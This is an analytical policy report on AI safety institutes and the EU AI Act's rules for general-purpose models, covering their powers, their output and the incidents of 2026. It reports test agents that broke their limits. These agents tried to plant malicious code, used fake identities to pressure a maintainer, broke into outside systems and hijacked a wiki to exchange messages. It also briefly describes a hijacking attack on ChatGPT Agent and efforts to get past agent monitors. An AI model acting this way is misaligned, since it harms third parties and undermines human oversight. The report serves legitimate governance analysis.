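In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, though in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

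Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. The runs affected one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and, in some runs, set up the task so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the intended limits. That does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

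The testers had given the agents open internet access to imitate the conditions of a human attacker, so the agents did not escape from their test environment. The testers also had not told them what they must not do online. The institute had judged this setup acceptable for earlier models and says it failed to revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

The institute responded about an hour after a security alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. The monitoring that detected it was not designed to watch the agents as they worked. OpenAI learned on 3 August that one of its models had been involved.

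This incident was probably not a stunt, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were meant to show off the power of developers' tools. A frightening result might help an institute that wanted a larger budget, but this institute disclosed its own mistakes along with the result. That is some evidence of honesty, though it would be stronger if the institute could have kept the matter quiet. It had to tell GitHub, where the agents had been active, and it contacted other affected parties, any of whom might have gone public.

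The institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. It also planned an independent review by METR, which would be better evidence that the changes work than the institute's own description.

### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the US government interrupted the British institute's access to new models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received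 the models, and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

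The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. The institute probably went without early access to some models for longer, because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story.

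The effect differed from model to model. Once a model is on general sale, government testers can use it like any other customer, though any flaw they find by then has already reached the public. They could not do even this with Mythos 5.1. They kept working on other models, and on 28 September, during the interruption, the institute published evidence that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

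The episode showed that the institute's access to models was poorly protected. Its arrangements with developers were voluntary, and although the British and American institutes had signed an agreement in April 2024 that included sharing access to models, an office in Washington was still able to interrupt the tests with a request.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need legislation to compel companies to share models. Such a law could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a developer a reason to resist a request from Washington. Even then, the testers might not have received the model, since the developer could have delayed its British release.

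### Verdict on the British institute

The evidence supports moderately high confidence that the British institute is a substantive response to the misuse of closed models. Two developers changed their safeguards after its tests and described the changes in enough detail that they are unlikely to have invented or exaggerated them. Confidence in the size of the effect is low, because nobody has separated the institute's contribution from the developers' other work.

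For loss of control, the institute may be substantive, but confidence in this verdict is low. It has developed tests for models that deceive their evaluators, and in July 2026 it described its attempts to get past the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. These outputs are useful, but there is much less public evidence that developers changed anything in response. Both verdicts could change quickly because the work depends on access that the institute cannot enforce.

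### From AISI to CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Together with the British institute, it then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published the results that November and December.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its most impressive known finding came a month later, when it discovered two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but when the testers combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they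 had logged in. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of the report.

Such a very quick repair is strong evidence that the finding mattered. But it was not a success for pre-deployment testing, because CAISI had studied the system before release and found the flaws only afterward, when users had already been exposed to them for a short time.

The centre's formal reach kept growing. In May 2026 the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

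### From CAISI to CAISSI

By then the centre was already in trouble. The government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also acts as the centre's director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. By November it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president's preferred term for AI. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News.

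Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim is plausible but less certain than the absence of a director or of the missing reports, which anyone can check.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Defenders think staff who work closer to the president could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be right. In the summer of 2026 the White House and the Commerce Department, rather than the centre, decided which models to restrict. A warning that reaches those officials directly is more likely to affect a release than one that stays at NIST. But if the officials ignore the warning, or ask the staff to soften it, the public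 cannot find out.

Publication would reduce this problem. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the government publishes crash-test data. The need to keep some results from attackers does not explain the centre's silence, because its earlier reports revealed no dangerous details and the British institute still publishes such reports.

The centre may still be testing despite the silence. In September the White House asked developers to wait for an American review, which implied that somebody in the government was conducting one. That could have been the National Security Agency, which has a formal role under Executive Order 14409. So the request is evidence that American testing continued, but very weak evidence that CAISSI was doing it.

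### Verdict on the American centre

The evidence grid gives these answers for the two bodies:

| Question | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| **What powers?** | None over developers | None of its own, though other officials can put pressure on developers |
| **What resources?** | Strong | Weak, with no permanent director |
| **What did it deliver?** | A long public record, including failures | Useful tests until mid-2026, then no public reports |
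| **What did developers change?** | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Safeguards at both, and a fast repair to ChatGPT Agent |
| **Did the risk fall?** | Probably, for some kinds of misuse | Probably a little in 2025; unknown since |

The American centre was a small but substantive response in 2025 (moderate confidence). Since August 2026 it has looked more symbolic than substantive, though confidence in this is low because a centre doing excellent work in secret would leave much the same public record. Either a developer's account of a flaw that CAISSI found this autumn or a new report with an unwelcome result about an American model would be enough to change the verdict.

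This verdict covers only the centre, not the export controls and other pressure that American officials used on developers in 2026.

### Whether the new names changed the work

Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill, who study how governments cut back policies, proposed a useful way to think about these renamings in 2014. They distinguished four strategies, according to whether politicians actually decide to cut something and whether they want people to notice:

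| Strategy | Decision to cut? | Visible? | What it might look like at an AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | No | No | Vacancies stay open and the budget fails to keep up with costs |
| **Arena shifting** | Yes | No | Another office takes over the decisions |
| **Symbolic action** | No | Yes | Ministers announce a break with the past but leave the work alone |
| **Active dismantling** | Yes | Yes | Ministers close the institute and say so |

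In dismantling by symbolic action, politicians want credit for ending a policy without facing the consequences of ending it. Britain's renaming fits fairly well. In February 2025, three days after Vice President JD Vance used a summit in Paris to criticise excessive concern with AI safety, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Computer Weekly reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also promised that its work "won't change". Beaumont later wrote that the new name reflected a "more focused remit".

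The institute's output supports Kyle. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the posts it lists from before the change was mainly about bias, so ministers dropped a subject on which it had published little. The institute also kept doing more than narrow security work. Over the next year it released tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, studied whether models hide their abilities, and ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

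The first American renaming was also mostly symbolic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a break with regulation that had held innovators back, but the testing agreements survived and the centre found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent the following month. Its public work may have shifted somewhat towards foreign competitors. The two joint evaluations it published with the British in 2024 covered American models, while the one in July 2026 covered a Chinese model. Three evaluations are too few to establish a trend, and testers can download an open Chinese model without permission.

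The second American renaming, unlike the first, gave the centre a more ambitious-sounding name, and nobody presented it as a cut. The losses came with little or no announcement. The vacant directorship and the missing reports resemble dismantling by default, and the informal line to the White House resembles arena shifting. The names were a poor guide to the centre's work, which continued in 2025 despite a worrying change of name. Much of the visible work stopped in 2026, when the new name might have seemed reassuring.

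Bauer and Knill describe strategies that politicians choose, but there is little evidence that anyone planned the centre's decline. Its staff may have left for better-paid jobs, and its directors may have lost ordinary office disputes, but the effect on the people the tests should protect is the same as if someone had planned it.

### Public expertise or borrowed credibility

Supporters of the institutes argue that even voluntary testing builds expertise that governments will need later. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state testers can use national security knowledge that outside evaluators lack. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the British institute has attracted excellent technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and that safety organisations around the world use its testing software. If Parliament passes an AI law, the regulator will be able to recruit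 people who have already tested dozens of frontier models.

How long this expertise lasts depends on whether it is held by staff or built into shared software. The American centre lost two directors in a few months and has lost other staff too, and their knowledge left with them. The British institute's main testing software, Inspect, is open source, so other testers could keep using it even if a government closed the institute.

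Critics worry that the institutes mainly help developers look responsible, and developers do benefit in this way. In its account of the British and American tests, OpenAI wrote that outside analysis builds trust in its systems, and listed wider adoption of AI among the results. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also gives building trust as one aim of publishing the institute's findings. On the day the British institute got its new name, ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it tests.

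Trust is a problem only when the safeguards don't deserve it, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* made this hard to judge. It disclosed that some recent models had very weak safeguards but did not name them. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore truthfully say that the government had tested its models, and customers could not distinguish that developer from one with good safeguards. Anonymity may have been necessary to get access to the models, since companies can refuse to take part.

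The British institute has since become more willing to name models. It published its critical findings about GPT-6 Astra while it depended on OpenAI's goodwill and the White House was asking OpenAI to hold back new models. An institute meant to make developers look good would have had strong reasons to wait.

The critics' argument applies better to the American centre as it is now. Five large developers can still say they have testing agreements with the US government, but outsiders cannot see what the tests found or whether the companies fixed anything. The agreements can keep reassuring people even if the centre's staff do very little testing.

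## Assessing the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can compel a developer to hand over a model, which neither the British nor the American institute can do. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions, but there was no public record of a fine, an order to change a model or a completed evaluation.

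### Which models the rules cover

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, can perform many different tasks. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These three duties do little about misuse or loss of control.

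Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines as a risk that is specific to highly capable models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if the Commission designates it or if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing this threshold, and the Commission can update the criteria as technology changes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

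A common approximation shows what the threshold means:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.5 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher.

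The EU's rules also cover open models with systemic risk, which the American framework of 2026 reportedly does not. However, an order to withdraw such a model would not affect copies that had already been downloaded.

Providers of systemic-risk models have four main duties beyond notifying the Commission. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model against theft and attack. All four are binding, but the wording is vague. For example, evaluations must reflect "the state of the art" (RGPD, *Article 55*), which could mean many things.

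### How the Code of Practice makes them precise

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to turn these duties into steps, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk:

| Duty in the Act | Main steps in the Code |
|---|---|
| **Evaluate the model** | Test for four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation. Use independent outside evaluators too, with some exceptions |
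| **Assess and reduce systemic risks** | Write a safety framework that defines unacceptable risk in advance; decide whether the model meets it; send the AI Office a report on the model |
| **Report serious incidents** | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm; the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is 5 days |
| **Protect the model** | State which kinds of attackers the defences must withstand, and build them to match |

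The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office how it does so.

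Most of the documents the Code requires go to the AI Office, and companies must publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral could therefore sign the Code and still have no published safety framework in July 2026 without necessarily breaking it. An assessor should mark many of the Code's duties as not publicly verifiable.

The AI Office may not be able to verify what providers declare about their own models. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations. The letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). New York City's law on hiring software had a similar weakness.

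### A year of duties without enforcement

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until a year later. Until then the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the gap. But on 30 July 2026, three days before the gap ended, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* described the panel's first meeting as recent, so the panel can hardly have provided alerts for much of the year.

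The delay mattered when the AI Office and its outside evaluators wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Commission sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesperson had said the powers due in August would secure access if necessary. Anthropic agreed two months before then, which suggests that the approaching powers helped, though the company had also been under public pressure.

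The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

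Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission could fine a provider just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Punishing a refusal may take time, because according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission would follow an unanswered request with another one before it could fine the company.

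Some of the procedures for enforcing the rules took effect only after the enforcement powers did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

### Forty people in the safety unit

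The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the team that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. That team is probably much the same group as the safety unit.

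Britain's institute has more than twice as many technical staff and doesn't have to supervise companies. The AI Office's safety unit has to read companies' reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases as well as evaluate models. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match the scale of its tasks.

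The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can call on the 60 members of the scientific panel, outside evaluators and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Panel members mostly have other jobs in universities, so they are better suited to advising on difficult cases than to testing every new model. The office could use its staff well by examining a few models closely, but developers would then know that most models were unlikely to be examined closely.

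### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August 2026, after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose model providers in the EU, said the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

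Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. Some providers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

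In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

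Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The grid's rule of thumb allows three years for the first use of a legal power, and the Commission sent requests for information after three weeks. But such requests take little effort, and a regulator that mainly wanted to look active would send them too. Opening a formal case would be politically riskier. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law, and he could renew that threat if the Commission opened a case against two leading American developers.

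Some of the Commission's allies think it has moved too slowly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But four months is a short time to build a case that could survive in court, and the research exemption makes this case unusually difficult.

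### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The drafters apparently did not consider what should happen if a company believes its test is contained but the model escapes.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the German think tank cep makes the case for the developers. It argues that the exemption applies because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. In cep's reading, the duties to report incidents and protect models fall on providers of models already on the market. If that is right, OpenAI had no clear duty under the Act to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

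The facts may be less favourable to OpenAI than this suggests. The Next Web reports that one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. Sol belongs to the GPT-5.6 generation, which went on general release on 9 July, so the exemption is a weaker defence for anything Sol did after that date.

The Act uses the term "real-world testing" for temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that wrongly thought its agents were confined had not planned such a trial. This weakens another argument the Commission could make, that the agents' actions were real-world testing because they affected real computers.

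A better argument rests on the duty to assess systemic risks, which covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. A company with systemic-risk models on the market arguably has to consider how its own testing could harm others. Officials seem to be considering a similar argument. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument doesn't require that anyone intended a real-world test, but an exemption that explicitly mentions testing could still defeat it.

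Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. If it sided with the developers, the Act would not cover the setting in which the clearest losses of control occurred in 2026. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts were asking in September whether the Act needed updating for models still in testing.

### What the law has changed so far

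Developers' safety frameworks are poor evidence of the Act's effect, because many companies had written or promised one before the Act's duties began. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it allows a rough comparison with companies that signed. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta was further along in implementing its framework than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which had all signed at least the safety chapter. This suggests that signing made little difference to implementation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Act, because the Act binds Meta too.

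The summaries of training content are more likely a result of the law, because companies had commercial and legal reasons to say little about their data. According to Euractiv, many provided only sketchy information or none at all. Better summaries would mostly help authors and artists enforce their rights and would do little to prevent a cyberattack.

OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to describe planned measures precisely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Under the Code, the deadline runs from the day a company learns of its model's involvement,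 so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met it.

OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the development and testing of advanced models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face. This change mattered more than any report. The entry is dated 19 August, five days before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. The break-in most likely prompted OpenAI's response, although the company also knew that the Commission's powers were about to begin.

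OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed safeguards because of flaws that the British and American institutes found. No public account describes a developer doing the same because of something the AI Office found, though such fixes might stay confidential, and the office has had little time to prompt any.

### The rules that were postponed

The EU postponed some parts of the AI Act in 2026, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The delay mainly affects "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National governments also got until August 2027 to set up sandboxes, where companies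 can test AI systems under supervision, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Whether a delay shows weakness or preparation depends on what people do with the extra time. Much of the groundwork was unfinished. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. If the rules had started on time, companies in some countries might have had duties that no authority was ready to enforce. The Commission is now using some of the time to consult on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and users of such systems could volunteer to test it.

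The EU also faced political pressure to delay. According to Uuk's October newsletter, the New York Times found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. So preparation and weakness both played a part in the delay. The new dates are at least fixed, and the Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A second postponement would be much stronger evidence of weakness, especially if member states still had not set up their authorities.

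### Verdict on the rules for general-purpose models

| Question | Answer in December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **What powers?** | Strong over models on the market; uncertain over internal tests | High |
| **What resources?** | A capable but small team, with too few people to examine every frontier model closely | Moderate |
| **What did it deliver?** | A detailed Code and formal requests within three weeks; no published evaluation or decision | High |
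| **What did developers change?** | Some new reports and summaries, and probably earlier access to Mythos; no known repair to a safeguard | Low, because much of the evidence is confidential |
| **Did the risk fall?** | Probably little so far | Low |

The rules are likely to prove substantive, but confidence in that forecast is only low to moderate. It depends mostly on the Commission's powers and its willingness to use them early, since there is hardly any evidence yet of safer models. These events over the following year should change the verdict:

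| Event | When | How it should change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **The Commission decides whether to open formal investigations** | December 2026 or January 2027 | Opening them would favour the substantive reading; dropping the matter without explanation after an American threat would count strongly against it |
| **The Commission or a court interprets the research exemption** | A Commission position could come with the investigations; a court ruling would probably take longer | A broad exemption would lower the answer on powers, unless legislators closed the gap |
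| **The AI Office evaluates a frontier model under its new powers** | Should happen by August 2027 | Absence would suggest that the office lacks staff or political support |
| **A developer describes a repair that followed an AI Office finding** | Any time | This would do most to improve the answer on what developers changed |
| **The AI Office's safety unit grows or shrinks** | When new staff figures appear | Growth well beyond 40 people would make regular evaluations more credible |
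| **Older models lose their extra time** | 2 August 2027 | Missing documents with no response from the AI Office would suggest weak enforcement |
| **The postponed high-risk rules begin** | 2 December 2027 | Another delay would lower confidence that the EU will keep its other deadlines |

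## When symbols have real effects and when they mislead

A declaration that doesn't improve any safeguards can still affect the risk indirectly. It may persuade people that somebody is dealing with the problem, which makes real measures harder to pass. It may also give officials a reason to act and give campaigners a promise they can quote.

### Whether the public was reassured

Critics think symbolic measures do harm because they calm the public, as Edelman and Newig described, and use up political attention. A minister who spends months preparing a summit has less time to work on a bill, and can later tell parliament that the government is dealing with the issue.

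Symbols do not seem to have calmed Americans about AI. In August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. After four summits, the figure was again 52%, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Roser (2026) in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. Roser compared five differently worded surveys, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a similar result in October.

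Newspaper coverage of ozone collapsed after Germany passed its Smog Act, but these survey figures did not fall in a comparable way. That counts against the reassurance argument, but not decisively. Concern might have risen even higher without the summits. The surveys also ask about AI in general, so someone who trusts the government to keep models from helping terrorists may still be angry about a data centre. And since January 2025 American leaders have mostly promised growth from AI, so Americans have had relatively little official reassurance.

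Reassurance should work best on people who trust the current government. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The pattern fits this prediction, since the president was a Republican, but Republicans may simply share their leaders' enthusiasm for AI. A better test would ask the same people, before and after an announcement, whether they think the government has the danger under control.

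Britain offers some evidence on political attention. Ministers now want international agreement before they introduce an AI bill, so diplomacy has become a reason for delay, but it did not cause the original delay. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, observed that Britain was already putting off legislation in 2025, even as it published a plan for AI's opportunities.

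Reassurance isn't always harmful. Boussaguet and Faucher studied how European governments used symbols during the Covid-19 pandemic and how France used them after the 2015 attacks. They found that symbols fostered solidarity as well as reassurance. Calm people may also follow emergency instructions better. Reassurance does harm when it leads people to relax about a danger that politicians will address only under pressure.

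### What a declaration can start

Supporters of declarations point to three benefits. Governments that agree on terms can compare their findings, and those at Bletchley settled on a working definition of "frontier models". A civil servant who wants money for testers can cite a text that the head of government has endorsed. A government that signs must explain itself if it later backs out.

There is some evidence that governments take these effects seriously. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the 2025 Paris summit, which would have been strange if they thought a signature had no consequences. In September 2026 a White House official said that Washington would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). This suggests that Washington expected such bodies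 to have some effect.

Refusing to sign a statement can also be symbolic. Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit to criticise "hand-wringing about safety", which suited an audience at home regardless of what the summit's statement contained. Backing out has also had few consequences so far. The United States helped found an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 and was opposing new oversight bodies two years later, with no obvious penalty.

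### Evidence from human-rights treaties

Researchers have studied similar questions for longer in human rights, where many governments have ratified treaties with little intention of changing their conduct. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared ratification with 166 countries' records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation over about four decades. Countries that ratified a treaty often behaved no better than otherwise similar countries that had not, and some behaved worse.

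Hathaway's explanation was that a treaty both sets rules and lets a government express a commitment. Where monitoring is weak, a government risks little by expressing the commitment, and doing so may relieve the pressure for reform. This is the reassurance argument again, but here the people reassured include foreign governments and campaigners. Hathaway did not conclude that countries should abandon the treaties. The comparison also cannot prove that ratification made any government's conduct worse, since a government may have ratified because its abuses had already attracted criticism.

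Some of the bad results may come from the data. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that human-rights monitors had become stricter and better informed over the decades, so a country whose conduct never changed would have received worse marks over time. After Fariss corrected for this, countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture tended to treat people better than countries that had not. Counts of AI incidents can likewise rise just because monitoring improves.

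Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui examined government repression between 1976 and 1999 in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They agreed with Hathaway that ratification alone seldom helped and was sometimes associated with worse abuse. But governments behaved better in countries whose citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. Their explanation, the "paradox of empty promises", is that insincere governments had helped make human rights a standard that activists could hold them to.

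The weak point in this argument is the claim that treaties improve conduct by helping activists. Citizens join international organisations more easily in freer countries, so freedom may explain both the memberships and the better conduct. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found in a second study, in 2007, that treaties made little difference in the most repressive states. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found the largest effects in countries between stable democracy and autocracy, where people had a reason to use a treaty and some chance of succeeding.

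For AI, this suggests that an empty promise becomes useful when somebody can detect a breach and embarrass or penalise whoever broke it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information. Google denied it and suffered no penalty, but without the commitments the parliamentarians could only have complained about secrecy in general. Many leading developers work in countries with free newspapers and independent courts, which helps this mechanism work. However, people outside a company may not know that it skipped a test, whereas a prisoner's family knows that the police have arrested him.

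### From Bletchley to Delhi

The same questions can be asked of each AI summit, starting with what would probably have happened without it:

| Summit | Main products | What would probably have happened anyway | Emphasis on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | A declaration on frontier risks; companies' agreement to outside tests; an international scientific report | A British testing body; some outside testing | Central |
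| **Seoul, May 2024** | Company safety commitments; a plan for a network of institutes | Safety frameworks at a few leading developers; British and American cooperation | Central, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| **Paris, February 2025** | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; very large investment announcements | Most of the investment | Minor |
| **Delhi, February 2026** | A broad declaration; company pledges on usage data and testing in more languages | Some of the usage data | One theme among several |

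The Bletchley summit probably changed the most. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), companies normally just briefed officials on their models' risks before the summit. At the summit, companies agreed to independent testing of their newest models. They had promised the White House something similar four months earlier, so the summit mainly added other governments and a larger audience.

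Mohanty and Bharadwaj also describe a "Bletchley effect", in which the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU set up institutes after Britain did. The list overstates the effect. Britain had announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Singapore's institute grew out of an existing university centre, and the EU's AI Office exists to enforce a law that the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The summit is a more plausible cause of the Canadian and Japanese institutes.

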